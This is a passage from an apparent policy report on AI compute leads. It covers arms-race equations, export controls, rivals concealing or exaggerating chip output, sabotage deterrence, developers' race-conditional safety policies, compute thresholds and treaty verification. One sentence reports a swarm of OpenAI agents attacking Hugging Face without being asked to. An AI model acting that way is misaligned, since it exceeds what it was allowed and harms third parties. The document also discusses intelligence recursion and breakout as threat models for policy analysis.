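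| Symbol | Richardson's meaning | Reading for compute |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | Each country's level of arms | The leader's and the rival's compute stocks |
| k, l | Reaction to the other country's arms | Units a side adds per year for each unit the other has |
| a, b | Fatigue, or the burden of its own arms | Units a side forgoes per year, because of cost, for each unit it has |
| g, h | Grievance | Units a side would add per year even if the other had none |

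The race settles at a stable level only if ab > kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, describe this as a requirement that economic self-restraint outweigh mutual fear. It is equivalent to the earlier condition that r × s is below 1. Leaving grievances aside, the leader stops building when ax = ky, or when it has k/a times the rival's compute. So k/a is the ratio r that the leader accepts after accounting for cost, l/b is the rival's s, and their product is below 1 when ab > kl.

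Solving the equations for the point where both sides stop gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

With a = b = 1, k = 10, l = 0.05, g = 0 and h = 5, the leader settles at 100 units and the rival at 10, as in the toy example. If the leader does something that raises the rival's grievance, h, from 5 to 10, they settle at 200 and 20. The race is still stable, but the leader needs another 100 units to keep its ten-to-one ratio.

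If the rival's reaction rises from 0.05 to 0.2, kl is 2 and ab is 1, so the race has no stable end. Higher costs could still stop it. If a and b are both 1.5, ab is 2.25, which is greater than kl, and both countries settle for less than they wanted. The leader accepts 6.7 times the rival's total, and the rival accepts 13% of the leader's.

Slow reactions can upset a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk analyse a version in which each side responds to both totals as they stood some time earlier, because intelligence gathering, parliamentary debate and factory building take time. With D = ab − kl, the race settles only if the delay is shorter than

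π / 4D × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)]

For the stable example above, the limit on delay is 0.92 years, or about 11 months. With a longer delay, each side overshoots and then overcorrects, and the swings grow. A later analysis found that an earlier one had set this limit three times too high. A leader that counts its rival's chips once a year and then takes months to build a data centre would probably react too slowly for a race with these numbers to settle. But the numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured k or l for compute.

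The historical support for the equations is weak. Richardson fitted them to the military spending of the two European alliances, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914. Smith points out that spending can grow exponentially without either side reacting to the other, for instance when a military industry lobbies for its own expansion. Most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

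For AI chips it is even harder to tell a reaction from ordinary growth. World capacity already grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if two countries doubled their stocks every year in reply to each other, the increase would look like normal expansion by cloud companies. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but officials can stop to think, so the equations need not predict what they will do. The model is most useful for showing which changes would help: a weaker reaction, a higher cost or a smaller grievance.

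### The security dilemma

A country that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in response, and the first country ends up no safer. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even if no country wants to attack another.

AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so a rival can't tell from a data centre what its owner intends. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. The two sides may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and in a crisis each could think it would win.

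A rival that wants only a fixed amount of computing power can avoid the spiral. Suppose B needs 20 units to protect its own networks and run its public services, and doesn't care how many A has. Once B has 20 and A has 200, both are satisfied. In Richardson's equations, l is zero, so kl is zero, and the race settles no matter what ratio the leader wants.

This works only if the leader reaches its ratio by building more computing power. If A stays at 100 units and uses export controls to hold B at 10, A has its ratio but B is below its floor, so B has a reason to resist even though it never wanted to catch up. A floor may also be a ratio in effect, because it rises as the leader advances. The critical mass of chips that Harithas thinks China needs, for instance, rises whenever the Americans train a bigger model.

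Rendall and colleagues argue that China has not obviously been racing so far. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public words or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence, with technology companies doing much of the lobbying. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if that story becomes widely believed. On this view, declaring a lead meant to hold off a rival could push China to become one.

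Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secretive government, and the same paper cites an October 2025 NBC report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues take the approval of H200 sales as a sign that the US government has not always behaved as if it were in a race either.

### What China has done

When the leader's main tool is export control, the rival can reply in several ways besides buying more chips.

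Beijing has reorganised the government to direct scarce resources. According to CSIS, Beijing created a Central Science and Technology Commission at the top of the Communist Party in 2023, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Ding also heads the group that approves semiconductor mergers and directs research money to "bottleneck technologies". He can therefore fund a breakthrough and then push companies to merge around it.

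Concentrating chips in a few projects lowers the share of the leader's compute that a rival needs. In the earlier example, B needed 20 units because it would commit only half its chips to one run. If it commits all of them, it needs only 10 units, s falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and B can match A's largest run even when A has its 10-to-1 ratio. B would then have no chips left for users or experiments while the run lasts. Harithas also reports that Chinese developers are already training models across several data centres, which would let them concentrate compute without moving the chips.

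Renting is cheaper and quicker than building. McGuire noted in his paper on Huawei that US rules let Chinese companies rent American chips through the cloud but not own them. He knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. Rented chips help a developer train its next model, but they do little for a planner worried about being cut off, because Washington can change the rules, as it did in November 2026.

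Beijing has also turned American chips away. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic, because Chinese companies were desperately short of compute. He saw only one alternative, that officials didn't realise how short they were. Washington has since approved the much better H200, and Beijing held up most of those too. This suggests a third explanation, that Beijing is keeping customers for Huawei and accepting less compute now in return for a stronger industry later. But it may still be bargaining, this time for Blackwells.

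Other replies have nothing to do with compute. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems use. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the US restrictions pushed Beijing into taking such controls seriously, and that the result will constrain American policy for a decade. This fits a point Smith takes from the economists Brito and Intriligator, that when size brings the leader growing advantages in one technology, its rivals have reason to compete with a different one. A compute ratio doesn't measure such replies, however much they harm the leader.

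#### Concealment

Harithas also expects China to hide what it has. It could put AI data centres beside aluminium smelters or large hydroelectric dams such as Three Gorges, where their demand for power would look normal. Chipmakers could keep their capacity and yields (the share of chips that work) secret. Officials might announce modest targets to keep American attention on the wrong numbers, and he suspects the target for the national computing network was one. He concludes that the United States may not learn of major Chinese advances until one to two years after they happen.

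If he is right, a time lead of six to nine months could disappear without anyone in Washington noticing. But his argument is a prediction based on imagining what a Chinese planner would do, and he gives no example of a hidden cluster. There is also some evidence against it. Huawei published a three-year plan for its chips in September 2025, with detailed specifications, and outside analysts found its Horinger site in satellite images. However, their highest estimate of the compute inside was about four times their lowest, so a rival's compute can remain uncertain even when its buildings are visible.

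American policy has also made counting harder. Triolo points out that the restrictions on US citizens and companies forced American firms to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories. Those employees had been among the few outsiders who could see what the factories were doing.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues that American export controls have helped Chinese suppliers grow. Chinese companies that couldn't buy American chips or tools bought Chinese ones, and the state invested heavily in the suppliers. Some Chinese toolmakers now compete with American firms outside China. American toolmakers also lost sales that would have paid for research. He cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found the controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they protect.

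McGuire argues that controls on chipmaking equipment have held China back. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is stuck at 7 nanometres, a manufacturing generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. In December 2025 he calculated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei doesn't plan to release a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by then, he estimates, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's total computing power.

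The two are partly talking about different things. Triolo is right that demand and investment have risen, and Epoch AI now expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, more than the million in McGuire's middle forecast. But Huawei's share of the two companies' combined output is still tiny, and some of its recent growth came from foreign memory and from processor dies made in Taiwan. Triolo shows that the Chinese chip industry is growing, but he doesn't estimate how far it would have got without the controls, so his evidence can't show that they sped it up.

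A ban on chips gives Huawei a captive market and a reason to expand, while a ban on equipment makes each additional chip harder to produce. In Richardson's terms, the first raises the rival's reaction and the second raises its costs. At present the effect on costs seems to be larger, and the evidence favours McGuire's view for the next few years.

The longer term is less certain. In 2022 SMIC reached 7 nanometres with older machines, which experts had thought impossible. It did so by splitting each pattern into several simpler exposures. Harithas reports that Huawei was testing a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, a type China can't buy, and hoped to use it for volume production by 2027. If that works, equipment controls will lose much of their force, and China will still have the suppliers that chip controls helped to create.

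### How a rival can game the rule

A rival that knows the standard can change what officials see. It gains by showing either more production or less, depending on how officials wrote the standard.

Under a pegged threshold that lets the rival buy as much as it makes, the rival gains by exaggerating its production. If it makes 5 units, it may buy 5 and will have 10. If it convinces officials that it makes 8, it may buy 8 and will have 13. Under an aggregate cap, the rival gains by hiding its production. Suppose the leader has 100 units and caps the rival's total at 10% of that. A rival that makes 8 units may buy only 2, but if it shows officials only 5, it may buy 5 and will have 13.

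| Standard | What pays for a rival that wants more American chips |
|---|---|
| Threshold pegged to the quantity it makes | Showing more output than it has |
| Threshold pegged to its best chip | Making a chip that looks strong on paper, in just enough volume to count |
| Aggregate cap or ratio | Hiding output, smuggled chips and foreign rentals |
| Time lead measured from published models | Holding back its best model |

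The SCALE Act would combine a peg to China's best chip with an aggregate cap, so China would want to show off one good chip while hiding its total. These aims conflict because a chip has to be in volume production before the peg moves, and those chips would also count towards the cap. This favours using both rules. But officials would judge chips partly by their specifications, and Huawei's 910C performs much worse in practice than its specifications suggest. China could use such a chip to raise the limit, then import American chips that perform as advertised.

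A show of strength may already have helped to loosen export controls. McGuire says Washington approved the H200 partly because it feared Huawei as a competitor. Huawei had heavily promoted its CloudMatrix and SuperPod systems as rivals to Nvidia's, but he estimates that even on generous assumptions it could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPods by 2027, against nearly 300,000 comparable systems from Nvidia. Huawei was presumably trying to win customers rather than influence licensing. Nvidia had its own reasons to take the competition seriously, since it wanted permission to sell.

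BIS's 50% rule avoids these problems by ignoring Chinese production. It caps sales to China at half of shipments for use in the United States, but a chip in an American data centre seems to count as American use even if a Chinese company rents it. If so, ten H200s rented to a Chinese company in Virginia could allow the export of five more to China.

If officials estimate a rival's chip output only once a year, the rival can time its expansion around the count. Output from a factory that opens just after the count won't be included under the cap for almost a year, and by the time officials find the factory, sellers may have delivered chips that nobody can get back. The estimate also becomes outdated when the rival hides nothing. If China's output grows 2.5-fold in a year, a figure that was exact in January is 60% too low by the following January. American sellers would then lose business they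 could safely have had under a peg to output, while under a cap officials would approve sales they should have refused.

Under the SCALE Act, the effect of one successful exaggeration could last longer than a year, because the limit on chip performance normally can't be lowered once it has risen. Officials could count every quarter instead, and they could hold back part of each year's allowance until a second estimate confirmed the first. Both measures would make orders less predictable for Nvidia and its customers.

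### Sabotage

Some leads may be so threatening that a rival would rather attack than try to catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid to control it alone, and the threat of sabotage should discourage states from trying. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

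*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't reassure Russia. Superintelligence projects are also easy to damage. Frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

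"Superintelligence Strategy" seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. It proposes that states agree on which steps would provoke a response and on a ladder of increasingly serious sabotage, so that a rival gets a warning before anyone does something drastic.

The critics' objections, as Hendrycks and Khoja report them, raise different problems:

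| Objection | Who makes it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China are only months apart, so neither will gain a decisive advantage | Wildeford and Delaney | Recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one |
| Stopping costs a state about as much as being sabotaged, since it loses the project either way | Rehman and colleagues | The threat still slows the project, adds costs and steers it towards safer methods |
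| Recursion could take days or weeks, too fast for a response | Abecassis | Most projections say months to years |
| Rivals can't see one another's progress well enough | Arnold | That is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM |

The second objection is the most serious. Deterrence normally works because the punishment is worse than giving up, but here it may not be. Hendrycks and Khoja more or less accept this when they say that the threat remains useful even against a state that ignores it. That leaves them with a way to delay a project, which is useful but weaker than a balance that keeps the peace by itself. Their answer to Arnold is a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't help a government decide when to strike on poor information.

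Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state over seemingly harmless research is hard to imagine. But they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion might bring a similar crisis. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which makes a confrontation more likely.

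The argument matters for the size of the lead even if sabotage is improbable. Most standards set a minimum lead, but there is also a maximum if a rival would attack rather than accept a decisive disadvantage. Nobody can state that maximum as a compute ratio. On Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, a 2-to-1 lead could be more alarming than a 10-to-1 lead if the leader had begun a recursion. The rival's ability to sabotage the leader also doesn't depend much on its own compute, and a country with hardly any might be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

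This is a particular problem for people who want a large lead so that the leader can be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety work and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would let the Americans get that far without starting a war. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. A rival that shares this doubt has no reason to count caution as a benefit of the American lead, and will judge the lead by what the United States could do with it.

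## The lead one developer wants over another

American developers can't use export controls on one another. If OpenAI or Anthropic falls behind in computing power, it can raise money and rent more, often from its competitor's supplier. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent from Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to rent from Microsoft, which had long supplied OpenAI.

Gaps in compute between these companies are therefore smaller than the gap between the two countries, and a poorer guide to who is ahead. OpenAI's compute advantage over xAI at the end of 2025 was worth less than four months, counting better algorithms, yet xAI had done the larger training run. Releases also come close together, and OpenAI released GPT-5 only four weeks after xAI's Grok 4. When a developer talks about its lead, it usually means that its best model is better than its competitors' models,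 or that competitors need some months to match it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, made some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another justification for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could force it to pause.

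In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If the pace has doubled, a three-month pause gives up as much progress as six months would have brought at the old rate.

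Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead in months, compute or test scores, or say what it means by "soon". The appendix also doesn't say who would judge these questions. Elsewhere in the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer settles questions of interpretation. Anthropic needs clear evidence about every competitor before the promise applies, but the promise ends if Anthropic simply stops believing it has the lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies.

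Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless and the rest are careful, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay in that case.

If Anthropic goes ahead in that situation because other developers are already creating much of the risk, it must report what it knows about how its models compare with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The report is the closest the policy comes to a published measure of the lead, although Anthropic may redact parts of it.

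OpenAI's 2018 Charter covers the opposite case, in which someone else is ahead. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger, it suggested, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This threshold measures how close the other project is to AGI rather than the size of its lead over OpenAI. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not say who would estimate the chance or from what evidence. It could also decline to help any competitor it judged insufficiently careful.

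The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause doesn't require a lead, so it doesn't define one. It applies only if another developer releases such a system, which outsiders can see, but OpenAI judges whether that developer's safeguards are comparable and whether the risk has changed.

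### "Racing to the Precipice"

A developer worried about a close competitor may cut its precautions to stay ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how cautious the leader can be without losing its lead.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

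score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| Another team's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

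Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chooses complete safety, its score is 0.5. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.7. Letting A win would give B only 0.5, so B races and A has to cut its precautions.

If A lowers its safety to 0.6, its score rises to 0.9. B can now win only with a safety level below 0.3, for a payoff of less than 0.3. Letting A win gives B 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so B has no reason to race. A wins with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability:

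leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 1, A's lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%. A lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety when enmity is 0.5, but the leader needs a lead of 1 when enmity is 1. So the lead a team needs depends partly on how much the other team minds losing.

#### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average chance of disaster when teams know less. Their formulas give these results:

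| Teams | µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it was going to win anyway, cutting corners would only make its AI more dangerous, and in the first three rows that is reason enough to take every precaution. A team that knows a competitor is close behind knows it has to cut precautions to win. In the first row, the leader's margin is large enough for complete safety in only a quarter of races.

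More information can reduce the danger. In the third row, where skill counts for less, the danger is lower when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. It is lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Reducing enmity always lowers the danger in this model, and having fewer teams usually does, so the paper recommends building trust and encouraging teams to merge.

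The model leaves out a lot, some of which the paper acknowledges. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that information is either perfect or absent, and that there is one race with one winner. Real developers release models every few months and learn from one another's. Customers may also punish an unsafe product, in which case caution can be profitable. Nobody has measured e or µ for real companies, so a lead of 0.3 can't be converted into months or FLOP, and the percentages aren't forecasts. The model's more believable result is that a leader with a smaller margin takes fewer precautions.

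In 2013 the paper compared the state of AI research to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with their releases and watch one another's closely, which brings them nearer to the case where everyone knows everything.

### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

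He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, so the plan includes an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

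Amodei relies on the American companies' joint lead over China, not on Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because the American companies would slow down together. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that he wants to protect this lead with chip controls and measures against distillation. But a slowdown of a year or two would be longer than the measured lead of six to nine months, so the plan works only if China also slows down or if Chinese progress depends on American progress.

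ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow the Americans. They follow through distillation, by reading published research and by using methods that American companies have already shown to work. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers could still catch up with what they had already seen, but would then have to make more of the advances themselves. ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute or automated research to use up much of the lead, but not all of it. It expects less harm from holding finished models back for longer, but doesn't count that as pacing because the developers' capabilities would keep growing.

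Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having nine times China's compute, not a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the same ratio gives it a greater advantage in speed. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. This matters because no American developer has the whole country's compute. On Epoch AI's estimates, a single Chinese project with all of China's chips would be roughly level with OpenAI.

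The New Indian Express doubts that withholding chips would make a pause safe. It describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

#### What critics say about the company in front

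Amodei's critics disagree about whether he asks for too much or too little. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw his proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop but objects that Amodei never shows what a lead in AI consists of, how large it must be or how long it must last.

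Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to companies regulating themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to lose from a common speed limit, because its rivals have to slow down too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still supported the proposal, which suggests that it isn't only a way for Anthropic to protect its position.

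Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained why Anthropic wants to be ahead. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy those practices. He writes that this works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

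Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does this and sometimes doesn't. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can still pull others upwards when it isn't leading, though less strongly. If so, a developer that mainly wants influence over safety doesn't need a lead, and can speed up the race less by staying level with its competitors or slightly behind. A developer that wants time to test a dangerous model before anyone else has one still needs to be ahead.

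### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can compare released models, but a developer may have had its best model for months without releasing it. To make its lead checkable, the developer would first have to choose which tests count, say how many months make a lead significant, and name who decides. It would then have to publish when its best internal model first reached each score, and disclose the compute behind that model and the computing power it owns, rents and has on order. Orders matter because a competitor with a large one arriving next month may not be behind for long.

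Anthropic already publishes some information of this kind. Its policy requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old at publication. Just before the next report, that information could be seven months old, which is too old to measure a lead of a few weeks. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already covered. The public would probably learn fairly soon that Anthropic had a highly capable model, but would not learn how close OpenAI was to having one unless OpenAI published the same information.

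If Armstrong and colleagues are right, full publication has a drawback, because competitors would learn exactly how close they were. An evaluator with access to several companies could avoid some of this by running the same tests on all their unreleased models and telling each company only whether its lead was above the agreed number of months. Amodei suggests METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, but he wants evaluators to check safety practices, not to compare companies' progress. A leader told "no" would also still learn that a competitor was close, which is when it starts cutting its precautions in the model.

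## Limits both sides accept, and how compute could be verified

Developers write their own promises and can rewrite them. Three laws instead attach duties to a fixed amount of training compute:

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
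| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties for large developers from January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident |

None of these laws forbids a training run, however large. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use compute because people often can't tell what a model can do until it has been trained. But a developer knows roughly how many FLOP it will use before it starts training.

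A fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. OpenAI used about twice the EU's threshold to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, when the threshold would have covered only the very largest runs. xAI used fifty times the threshold for Grok 4. Once the largest runs reach 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer using a hundredth of that will also cross the EU's threshold. Belfield writes that governments intended the 10²⁶ threshold to rise so that it affected only a few frontier systems. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the state's definition.

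Capable models can already stay below compute thresholds because better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, and raising the thresholds would make this problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 falls below California's threshold and that Kimi K2.5 falls below even the EU's, although Kimi K2.5 scores far higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because Chinese developers are short of chips, they are especially likely to build strong models that fall below a compute threshold.

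### A treaty ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wants to ban large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

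The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. DeepSeek used about four times as much compute for R1, and xAI about 500 times as much for Grok 4. Fewer than 300 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach the ceiling in 100 days. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the ceiling too high could be disastrous.

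They accept that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In the toy example of 100 units against 10, both sides would have more than enough compute for the largest legal run, so the ratio between their largest new runs would fall to 1 to 1. But the leader would keep more than the quotation suggests, because it would still have ten times as many chips and could use them to run existing models, which the draft allows. Its best existing models would also stay ahead, since nobody could legally train a better one, though the leader would give up the chance to extend its lead.

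The leader's extra chips would matter again if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues worry about "breakout", in which a country abandons the limits and quickly builds superintelligence with chips it already has. If both sides broke out on the same day, the one with 100 units would start with a tenfold advantage. A rival that foresaw this might refuse to sign unless the leader also reduced its stock of chips.

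Better algorithms would weaken the ceiling over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, about half an H100 could do in three years what 16 do today. Progress can also arrive with little warning, since the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and to check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

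Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the agency would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4×10²² within three years. Lowering the limit is simpler than policing ideas, but someone would have to measure algorithmic progress, and the earlier estimates of it vary widely.

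### Equal caps, frozen ratios and limits on growth

Two governments might want to limit each other's chip stocks without accepting MIRI's view of the danger. Suppose that both stocks would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, starting from 100 and 10. The form of the limit largely decides what happens to the lead:

| Agreed limit | Leader after two years | Rival after two years | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
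| None | 625 | 62.5 | 10 to 1 |
| Equal cap of 100 on each stock | 100 | 62.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Ratio frozen at 10 to 1 | 625 | 62.5 | 10 to 1 |
| Growth of at most 50% a year | 225 | 22.5 | 10 to 1 |
| At most 20 new units a year for each side | 140 | 50 | 2.8 to 1 |

Under the equal cap, the rival catches up with the leader about six months later. The leader would probably accept this only if it feared the race more than it valued being ahead. An equal cap of 10 would be harsher, since the leader would have to give up 90 of its units at once.

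Freezing the ratio between the two sides' computing power protects the lead but slows neither side down. It also writes the rival's inferiority into a treaty. The Japanese navy resented for years the lower ratio Japan accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Limiting both sides to the same percentage growth preserves the ratio less openly and slows both down. The rival's officials would no doubt see that this keeps them behind, but they might find it easier to defend a rule that sounds the same for everyone.

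An equal limit on new units falls between these positions. The leader stays 90 units ahead, but the ratio moves towards parity over many years. This limit suits a leader that wants time rather than permanent dominance, and it gives the rival a reason to stay in the agreement.

Limits on growth are also easier to verify. Inspectors would mainly need to watch the few chip factories, whereas an equal cap or a frozen ratio also requires an accurate count of every existing chip.

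### What inspectors would check

Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so neither would take the other's word for that count. A verification system would start with a declaration in which each side lists its chips by type, serial number, owner and site, along with any training runs the agreement covers. Inspectors would then check the declaration against evidence that the chips' owner doesn't control.

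#### Chips made and sold

Factory and sales records give a total to compare with what owners declare:

chips that should exist = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

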